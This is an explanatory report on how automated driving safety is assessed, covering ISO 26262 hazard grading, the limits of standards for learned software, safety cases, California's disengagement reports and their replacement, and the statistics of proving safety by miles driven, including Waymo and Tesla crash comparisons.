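# How automated driving moved from miles driven to safety cases, and what that suggests for frontier AI

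## Background: functional safety, safety cases and learned software

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. Before a company puts one on a public road, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. For the electronics in ordinary cars, the industry already decides this using functional safety, the engineering discipline that limits harm caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Its standard for cars is ISO 26262. The method works well for a brake controller but rather badly for software that has learned from examples to recognise a pedestrian, and people who work on automated driving have since relied increasingly on an older method, the safety case.

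### How ISO 26262 works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Functional safety* in 2011 and revised it in 2018. The standard adapts IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, to road vehicles. It covers only hazards that arise from "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electronics (ISO, 2018). The first edition explicitly excluded nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it (ISO, 2011).

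Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) applied the early steps of the standard to ordinary brakes with antilock, traction and stability control in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. They first limited the analysis to the pedal, control module, hydraulics and sensors, leaving out the engine and steering, which they assumed worked. Then they listed what could go wrong at the level of the whole car and arrived at nine hazards. One is unintended deceleration, in which the car slows more, or faster, than the driver or another vehicle system has commanded.

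Unwanted braking does little harm in an empty car park but may kill someone on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The analysts therefore listed 201 driving situations, which combined speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians, and used them to score the hazards on the standard's three scales.

| Class | Severity of harm | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
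|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

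The three scores together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous development must be. The levels run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Below A is QM, for quality management, where ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements. The standard gives the conversion as a table, which for classes of 1 and above is equivalent to adding the three scores: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

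Grade D requires a total of 10, which is only possible with the top score on every scale. Becker and colleagues graded unintended deceleration D, so in at least one situation they must have judged it possibly fatal, in circumstances that come up often, with a driver who can do little about it. Their worked example for the opposite hazard, loss of braking, has the same scores. A driver brakes hard at between 40 and 100 km/h in heavy traffic on a road with moderate bends. A collision could kill (3), this kind of driving can take up more than a tenth of time on the road (4), and a driver whose brakes do not respond has few options (3). A car that swerves of its own accord during an emergency manoeuvre with heavy braking at high speed is just as deadly and just as hard to control, but such manoeuvres are uncommon (2), so the grade for that situation drops to B. If one hazard gets different grades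 in different situations, the strictest applies.

The arithmetic looks more exact than it is. Two of the analysts could not agree whether unintended acceleration in heavy traffic at over 100 km/h was "normally controllable" or "difficult to control", and a difference of one class changes the grade by a whole letter. Controllability also depends on someone being able to react. ISO defines it through the timely reactions of the people involved, including passengers and bystanders, but in practice that mostly means the driver. It is not obvious what the scale measures when there is no driver.

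Each hazard then becomes a safety goal with the same grade, such as preventing unintended deceleration under all operating conditions, at ASIL D. Becker and colleagues turned eight such goals into 198 written requirements, 91 of them for the control module. One requires, roughly, that at start-up the system check the communication channels to the parts that support antilock, traction and stability control, and issue no electronic braking command until the check succeeds. If the check fails, the system must switch off the affected function within a set time and show the driver an amber warning. This requirement is specific enough for an engineer to implement and a tester to verify.

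From here the software follows the V model, which pairs each level of requirements and design with a matching level of testing. On the way down, engineers refine the safety requirements into an architecture, the architecture into unit designs, and the unit designs into code, checking each refinement against the level above it. On the way up, they test the units, then the units joined together, then the complete software against the safety requirements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods that the software part of the standard prescribes for this work, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL.

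The process relies mainly on rigorous development rather than on measuring how often the software errs. Salay and Czarnecki make explicit the principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This requires a complete written specification of what the component has to do, because each check along the way compares a piece of work with a specification.

### What changes when software learns from examples

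Engineers can write a specification for brakes, but nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian. It would have to list conditions that every pedestrian meets, including a child in a carnival costume and a man bent double over a pushchair, and that nothing else meets. People seem to grasp such categories partly through rules and partly through examples. Developers therefore take a similar approach. They collect labelled images and adjust a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels.

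Salay and Czarnecki give good reasons not to treat the training images as the specification. A specification covers every input of a given kind, of which there may be infinitely many. For example, the requirement "Apply no braking that nobody has commanded" holds at any speed on any road. A training set covers only the images in it, and there is no guarantee that they represent what the car will meet. The situations that matter most for safety are often rare, so the data may contain few of them, and the streets may come to differ from the data over the years. Training also cannot replace verification, because it fits the network to those same images, which makes agreement with them almost automatic.

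A reviewer cannot make up for a missing specification by reading the network like code, because what it has learned is stored in numerical parameters that people cannot interpret. Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would still apply under each of these two problems, giving double weight to the highly recommended methods. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, even if people can interpret the implementation. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A network that recognises pedestrians typically has both problems. The percentages count methods and do not measure danger on the road, but it is hard to see how the standard could lose so many of its checks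 and still provide the assurance it promises.

A network can also make an error without any fault. For example, it might miss a person in a dark coat at dusk even though the hardware works, the programmers made no identifiable mistake, and the network computed exactly what its parameters dictate. A search for malfunctions would not find the cause. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind under the title "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

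Retraining adds a further difficulty because it can shift all of a network's parameters at once, which makes it unclear what was altered. An engineer who edits conventional software can identify the changed lines and repeat the checks they affect, and ISO 26262 lets developers tailor the safety lifecycle to the alteration. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from engineers and researchers in the aviation, rail and car industries, trace the difficulty to two differences from conventional software. Data, rather than written instructions, determine what a learned component does, and learning is stochastic, whereas conventional software is essentially deterministic. They also note that the optimisation that sets the parameters may stop at a solution that is merely better than its neighbours, so two training runs need not produce the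 same result.

A new version may therefore do better on average but worse on some case that the old one handled. How much behaviour changes between versions will differ by system, and a developer would have to measure it each time. Evidence about the old version applies to the new one only as far as somebody can argue that it does. ISO is preparing a third edition of the standard, which is meant to tailor the software part to machine learning, but the automotive electronics consultancy Kugler Maag does not expect it before 2027, according to its *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*.

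### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, resting on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept. The evidence is what the developer has to show for it: test results, analyses, records from service. The argument explains why that evidence, if sound, makes the claim believable. An invented and much shortened case for the brakes described above might read:

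- Claim: no single electronic fault will make this car brake hard when nobody has commanded it.
- Argument: the electronics can brake the car only through the control module, and a second processor checks the module's commands and shuts off electronic braking before the car slows dangerously.
- Evidence: results of tests in which engineers injected faults into the control module at different speeds, and a review which found that the two processors share no power supply.

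Most of the value is in the middle line, because without it a reader must guess how the test reports support the claim. With it, a sceptic can challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether one software mistake could be in both processors. A full safety case contains many such claims, each supporting a broader one. It also states its limits, since an argument about this car may not hold for the same electronics in a lorry. In the usual arrangement, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

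Safety cases come from high-hazard industry in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following set rules for product design. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow the rules without thinking through how its own installation might fail. Safety cases spread through these sectors as the alternative, and later into defence and aerospace.

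Safety cases are widely used, but their effect on safety is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues recommend them but concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. Critics object that a convincing case is very hard to write and to review properly, so it may reassure people who ought to be worried. Safety engineers speak of "paper safety" when a case is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues want developers to guard against this by starting the case when they start the design and revising it until the system is retired.

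ISO 26262 already calls for a safety case. Salay and Czarnecki describe it as chiefly an argument that the developers carried out the lifecycle steps with adequate rigour, with a trail from every hazard to the test results. Buhl and colleagues instead require the case to argue for an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and do not consider a record of good process sufficient. The two arguments are nearly equivalent for a brake controller but not for learned software, because the lifecycle steps depend on a specification that nobody can write. The developer then has to argue about the outcome more directly, and in 2020 an American standard, UL 4600, set out what such a case must address for an autonomous product. The idea of including learned software in a safety case predates UL 4600, and Salay and Czarnecki cite earlier work by Kurd and colleagues on criteria for neural networks.

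Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now use safety cases too. The automated driving industry adopted them earlier for learned software, which raises the questions of why it did so and how closely frontier AI developers will follow the same path.

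## California's disengagement reports, 2014–2026

For about ten years, people judged a self-driving company's progress by its miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when automated mode ends during a test, either because the system failed or because the safety driver, who monitors the system from inside the vehicle, took over. The figures came from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began licensing tests on public roads in 2014 and required every permit holder to count its disengagements.

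### What manufacturers had to count

The DMV's order, which Autoblog reprinted in *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014), allowed tests only with a trained safety driver in the driver's seat and $5 million of coverage for damages. Manufacturers had ten days to report any crash that caused injury or damage, and they had to send the DMV a summary of their disengagements by 1 January each year.

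The definition of a disengagement was fairly narrow. It covered only cases where automated mode ended because a failure in the technology was detected or because safe operation required the safety driver to take control immediately. Switching the system off at the end of a shift did not count. Taking over because a cyclist looked unsteady might count, depending on whether the manufacturer judged that safe operation had required it.

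For each month, the summary had to give the number of disengagements, the type of road, the circumstances, whether the disengagement was part of a planned test, and the miles each vehicle had driven in automated mode. It also had to give the time between an alert and when the driver took control. The DMV later revised these requirements. By 2024, the section of the California Code of Regulations headed *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* also covered vehicles with no driver, and required reports to state who or what had ended automated mode and why, in language a non-technical person could follow. It no longer required reports to include reaction times or say whether the test was planned.

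### What the early reports contained

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues at the University of Illinois analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2016. Their data covered 144 vehicles from 12 manufacturers, 1,116,605 miles in automated mode, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents.

The reports came as scanned documents, and each manufacturer used its own layout. The researchers ran text recognition on the scans, typed in by hand what the software could not read, and converted everything to one format. They then built a dictionary of phrases from the logs, and a program gave each disengagement the fault label whose phrases it shared most. The program labeled "software module froze" a software fault, for example, and "didn't see the lead vehicle" a recognition fault.

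The researchers attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning (about 44% to perception and 20% to planning and control). That is what one would expect of components that nobody can fully specify. However, the published breakdown leaves out Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and Cruise, which together reported about 70% of all disengagements, and the researchers set Tesla aside because they could classify almost none of its entries. The remaining data come mostly from Delphi, a parts supplier, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project.

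The averages are no easier to interpret. Overall, there was one disengagement every 210 miles, but few manufacturers had a rate close to that. Waymo drove 95% of the miles and had 9% of the disengagements, or one every 2,285 miles. The other manufacturers together had one about every 12 miles. Bosch had more than one per mile, but Bosch and Cruise labelled all of theirs as planned tests. The researchers understood this to mean that the firms had planned the tests but the disengagements had occurred naturally. Volkswagen reported that one driver took nearly four hours to respond to an alert, but that time is presumably a mistake.

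It is also unclear whether different manufacturers' disengagements were comparable. Waymo had one accident for every 18 disengagements and Delphi one for every 572. Delphi's ratio is based on a single accident, so it could easily have been very different, but Banerjee and colleagues also suspected that manufacturers judged the severity of disengagements differently. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that the test cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. That multiple is too high by an unknown amount, because the human figure covered only crashes on highways and freeways, while the test cars' figure included minor collisions on any road.

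### How the filings became a league table

The DMV published the reports every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. When the 2019 figures came out, VentureBeat, a technology news site, went through the industry company by company and described the reports as one of the few ways to compare the leaders. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported the same figures alongside analysts' valuation of Waymo at more than $100 billion, which made it easy for investors to connect the two.

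| Company, 2019 | Miles in automated mode | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 6,476 |
| Nuro | 68,762 | 34 | 2,022 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 118 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 95 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 1,667 | 26 |

Baidu ranks first, with four cars and six disengagements. Three more disengagements would have put it behind both Waymo and Cruise. Cruise, which General Motors backed, reported the two halves of the year separately, and its miles per disengagement rose from 7,635 to 20,110. It attributed the increase to upgrades and revised testing procedures, and nobody outside the company could tell how much came from better software.

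### Same software, different scores

Suppose two firms run the same software on the same roads for 100,000 miles each. Each firm's software gets into 100 situations that would make a careful person reach for the wheel. Without help, it would recover in 90 of them and hit something in the other 10.

The first firm tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt. They do so 100 times, and the firm reports 1,000 miles per disengagement. The second firm tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely. They take over in the 10 dangerous situations and in 10 more that look just as dangerous, so the firm reports 5,000 miles per disengagement. If one of those takeovers comes too late, the car crashes. The first firm could improve its score without changing the car, by replaying all its takeovers in a simulator and reporting only the 10 that would have ended in a collision.

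| Practice | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over early, report everything | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Take over late, report everything | 20 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Take over early, report after simulation | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |

The numbers are invented but the practices are realistic. Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, noted that the more sophisticated teams reconstructed takeovers in simulation. He guessed that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to isolate the disengagements that were truly needed for safety, while those below might not be. A company that filtered this way could argue that it was following the definition, since the replay showed that safe operation had not required a takeover. But its report then depended on the results of its own simulator,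 which outsiders could not check.

Route matters at least as much. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora and a former head of Google's project, asked whether 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads could be compared with 100 miles in a busy city such as Pittsburgh. Aurora's own rate hardly changed between 2018 and 2019, from 11.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 10.6. Yet the company says that in a typical mile in 2019 its cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as the year before. If that is right, the system improved much more than the rate suggests. Waymo's figure later fell sharply when it changed to a new vehicle, around the time it moved testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, and Templeton could not separate the two effects.

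Many of the written explanations were too vague to make up for this. The law firm Fenwick (2020) found that "perception discrepancy" was the most common reason given, and that it could mean anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction. The Toyota Research Institute described almost all of its disengagements as proactive ones by the safety driver. Aurora made a more useful distinction internally, though the state did not require it. It separated takeovers made because the driver feared something unsafe from those made ahead of a situation the system had not yet learned to handle.

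The more serious worry is that the ranking discouraged safety drivers from taking over. They protect the public by taking over when in doubt, but every such takeover made their employer look worse. Urmson described a related pressure not to switch the system on at difficult moments. Delaying a takeover and leaving the system off both improve the score, and delaying a takeover also puts people at risk. Urmson and Templeton describe the incentive but don't document cases of drivers giving in to it, so it is hard to say how often they did. Still, a safety regulator would not want to create that incentive, even if most companies resisted it.

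By early 2020 the companies were saying much of this themselves. Waymo wrote on Twitter that the disengagement metric gave no relevant insight into its system and did not distinguish it from competitors. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, called the idea that disengagements show readiness for commercial service "a myth". Aurora's Urmson considered the rate misguided as a benchmark. Aurora had a poor score to explain away. Waymo and Cruise ranked near the top and had less reason to complain, though all three stood to gain from disclosing less. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer quoted in Claims Journal, thought some of the objections were valid and others disingenuous, because the companies could have better explained the circumstances of each disengagement. The DMV's spokesman said the agency had never intended the reports for comparing companies.

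### Why the reports were still worth having

The best argument for the reports is that they were, as Claims Journal put it, the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they had no such disclosure rules. Fenwick thought that what companies published voluntarily tended to read like promotional material. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018, called the crash and disengagement reports "a window into the state of self-driving technology" and used them to argue that the cars were not ready to go without a human driver. Banerjee and colleagues knew of no other public data on failures of automated vehicles, so they could not have done their study without the reporting mandate.

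Readers could also use the reports to identify an immature project. For 2018, Uber reported a disengagement every 0.4 miles and Waymo one every 11,017, a gap of more than 25,000-fold. Differences in caution or route are unlikely to account for that. In the invented example, reporting practice alone changes the score by a factor of ten, so the gap between Uber and Waymo probably reflects a real difference, while the 8% gap between Waymo and Cruise in 2019 means nothing. People mostly used the reports to decide which of the mature projects was best, and they were useless for that purpose.

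### Abolition and the replacement metrics

As late as April 2025, the DMV planned to collect more disengagement data. Under the proposal in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), makers of automated trucks who wanted credit for test miles in other states would have had to report their disengagements there and what they had done about them. The industry objected collectively. On 3 December, the department opened for comment a revised draft that replaced the annual reports with reports of particular incidents, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

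California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules adopted on 28 April 2026 explains that the department removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department accepted the companies' argument that safety drivers often end automated mode for routine or discretionary reasons that reveal little about whether the system has failed.

The argument is sound, but the department describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. The regulation only ever covered failures and takeovers that safety required. Some of the irrelevant disengagements in the reports therefore came from reading the definition too loosely, and clearer guidance with occasional audits might have removed them. Those measures would not have made the routes comparable, and a company could still have ranked lower because its drivers were cautious.

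Three kinds of report replace the old one, each filed separately.

- **System failures**, for tests with a safety driver. The manufacturer reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. Each report gives the time, the coordinates and the cause in plain language.
- **Immobilisations**, for driverless vehicles that get stuck. The report covers manual intervention, whether somebody drives the car by hand or, where it has no controls, a remote driver helps.
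- **Hard braking**, in automated mode on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph).

Manufacturers must also report their test mileage every month, so journalists will still be able to calculate rates.

The braking measure is the hardest to manipulate because it depends on physical thresholds rather than anyone's opinion of what safety required. It leaves out slower streets, including those with limits of 25 mph or less, where the department is concerned about residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores. The department dropped its plan to require an account of what caused each event after manufacturers complained about the work involved, but it can still ask about individual incidents.

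The system-failure report only partly solves the problem of the two firms with identical software. Precautionary takeovers no longer count against the cautious firm, but the manufacturer still decides what counts as a malfunction or degradation. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat although nothing has broken, and the safety driver brakes in time. The old definition clearly covered that takeover. The new one, read narrowly, does not, and there may be no braking event to report either, because the human did the braking. The permitted causes include weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the department intends a wider reading, but much will depend on how it enforces the rule.

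The 2026 rules also require a safety case before driverless testing, but they keep a mileage minimum. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires a company testing light vehicles to drive at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and then at least 50,000 without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. At its 2019 rate, Waymo's California fleet would have driven 50,000 miles in less than two weeks.

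## Miles driven as proof of safety

A company that drives California's minimum of 50,000 miles learns almost nothing about how often its cars would kill someone. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, so a fleet of ordinary human drivers would have a 99.95% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a death. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough. They concluded that no developer could realistically drive that far before releasing the cars.

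### The calculation

Suppose a fleet has R deaths per mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − R, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − R)ⁿ, provided that every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects another. Testers want n to be so large that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would probably not get that far. For a confidence level C, they set its chance of doing so at 1 − C:

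(1 − R)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − R). When R is tiny, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R, so

n = −ln(1 − C)/R

For 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3, and dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. Driving that far would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 mph. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. That would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

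The 275-million-mile requirement assumes that nobody dies. If x is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the chance of seeing at most one is e⁻ˣ(1 + x). That chance falls to 5% when x is about 4.74, so one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A second death raises it to about 578 million. A company also cannot aim for 275 million miles and continue to 435 million if somebody dies, because with two chances to pass, a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

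Passing would also prove fairly little, namely that the cars are probably no worse than people. A fleet that really was 20% safer would have only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so it would usually fail. To prove a margin over human drivers, testers have to see enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart. If H is the human rate and A the improvement as a fraction, Kalra and Paddock's formula amounts to

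n = (1 − A)(1.645 + 0.842)²/(A²H)

The first number in the bracket sets the confidence level at 95%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles. Because the formula divides by A squared, detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so detecting improvements in their rates takes far fewer miles.

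| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if close to human | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

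Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human fatality rate as known and fixed. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put it at 1.20 for 2024 in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

Software engineers had run into the same limit long before. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not show that life-critical software fails as rarely as people require. Aircraft designers may allow no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year using Bayesian statistics. Someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then watches a system run for t hours without failing, should put the chance of it surviving another s hours at t/(t + s), which is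 one half when s equals t. By the same reasoning, 275 million miles without a death would justify only a 50% chance of no deaths in the next 275 million. Those miles would make a death rate as high as that of human drivers unlikely, but they would not rule out many lower rates at which somebody would still die fairly soon.

### Changing software and rare situations

The formula treats R as fixed, but developers keep changing the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warned that every update could invalidate previous experience, and guessed that updates might come weekly. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles through March, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June, so its fleet drives roughly 4 million miles a week. If Waymo released a new version every week, the fleet would drive less than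 2% of the 275 million miles on each one.

Discounting the miles driven by earlier software versions is too harsh if most updates change very little, although that is harder to argue after retraining. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would make each comparison statistically weaker. The pooled result fairly describes the service's record so far, but it mixes old and new versions.

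The other difficulty is that much of the risk may come from very rare situations. Suppose a system has 109 weaknesses, each triggered once in 10 billion miles and always killing one person. Together they would cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate. In 275 million miles, the fleet would encounter about three of them, and fixing all three would cut the death rate by less than 3%. Real risks are probably less evenly spread, and engineers can often fix a whole family of related situations at once, but a fleet can still drive a very long way without encountering most of what could go wrong.

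Waymo points out that at its scale many challenging situations, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, happen regularly. That is a good answer for situations that are rare for one driver but common for a fleet, although it does not help with situations that are rare for the fleet too.

Cars that share software can also fail together. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, give two examples in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). A botched update, or a power cut that disables traffic signals, could affect hundreds of cars at once. The RAND formula assumes that each mile is independent of the others. If that is false for a fleet, it could have an excellent record for 300 million miles and then several fatal crashes in an afternoon.

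### Waymo's injury comparisons

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode, too few to compare even injury rates with those of human drivers. Injury rates can now be compared. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison at 7.1 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark.

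Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, extended this to 56.7 million miles, all without a human driver. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rate for each with a benchmark built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly.

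The human benchmark matters as much as the mileage. Waymo's researchers base it on passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where the service runs, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. For both Waymo and human drivers, they count vehicles involved in crashes, regardless of fault. The Waymo crashes come from reports that the federal regulator requires. The newest count, through June 2026, uses the same methods.

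| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance, and the obvious objections do not explain them. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but their airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the rate of crashes with airbag deployment was also 82% lower.

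It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to the software. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. Waymo says a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers cannot be calculated from public mileage data. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, and the results do not cover snow or freeways. But the average driver is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo's service has made these streets safer.

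Waymo has an interest in the answer, so independent work is valuable. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published its own comparison for four cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* examines the mix of crash types. Its results point the same way as Waymo's, but it doesn't use mileage, so it cannot produce a crash rate.

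Nobody can yet do the same for the rest of the industry, because the federal reporting order covers crashes but not miles. Scanlon and colleagues write that only Waymo has published enough data for a rigorous analysis. They work for Waymo, but IIHS also considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. California at least required every permit holder to include mileage in its disengagement reports.

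### What 271 million miles cannot show about deaths

Waymo's total is now very close to the RAND figure of 275 million miles, but the company does not claim to have nearly proved that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. It says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it drives, and it gives no separate death rate.

The threshold depends on the benchmark. At the 2024 national rate it is 250 million miles, which Waymo has passed. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* uses a round figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which requires 300 million. Neither is quite the right comparison, because national rates include country highways and motorcycles, while Waymo's results cover surface streets in five urban areas. The threshold also assumes no deaths. One death would raise a 275-million-mile threshold to 435 million,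 even if a speeding driver caused it by hitting a stationary Waymo, because Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault.

The best indirect evidence on deaths is the serious-injury figure, which includes them. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The true number may be somewhat higher, because Waymo classes a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. Serious injuries have fallen by more than injuries in general, and it would be surprising if deaths had not fallen too.

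Koopman and Widen doubt that anybody yet knows how well less severe crashes predict deaths, particularly if one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and the crashes that kill human drivers are not necessarily the ones that software would fail to avoid.

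### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla has for years published how many miles its customers drive per crash while using its driver-assistance software, next to a much lower figure for the average American car. The comparison resembles Waymo's, but a driver supervises Tesla's software. Any crash the driver prevents improves the figure, so it cannot show how the software would perform without supervision.

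It is also a poor measure of what the software adds to the human driver. People may use driver assistance more on easy roads, and Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. A system used mainly on the safest roads could therefore look several times better than average without preventing any crashes.

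The cars differ as well. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer fits automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then adds an automation feature that causes some. The car is still safer than the average older car without such braking, and the manufacturer credits the automation. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall (2023) in which early adopters of an automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment, although they still did much better than the American fleet as a whole.

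Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when the two rates count different things. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, or one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles. A manufacturer counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 540,000 figure would make its vehicles look too dangerous. Counting only crashes that set off an airbag, and comparing them with every crash the police recorded, would make its vehicles look too safe.

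Miles per crash can also mislead, because the same increase can prevent different numbers of crashes. Raising the figure from 250,000 to 500,000 halves the number of crashes over a given distance, while raising it from 750,000 to a million cuts the number by only a quarter.

None of this shows that Tesla's software makes driving more dangerous. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same cars with the software on and off, on similar roads and with similar drivers.

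### Who bears the remaining risk

Even a perfectly measured average does not show who is killed or why. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but the people it kills are all children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because the cars roll through stop signs. They do not expect the public to accept either outcome, and they do not want a good average to excuse negligent driving in a particular case. Someone who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They agree that automated cars should do better than human drivers overall, but do not think this is enough.

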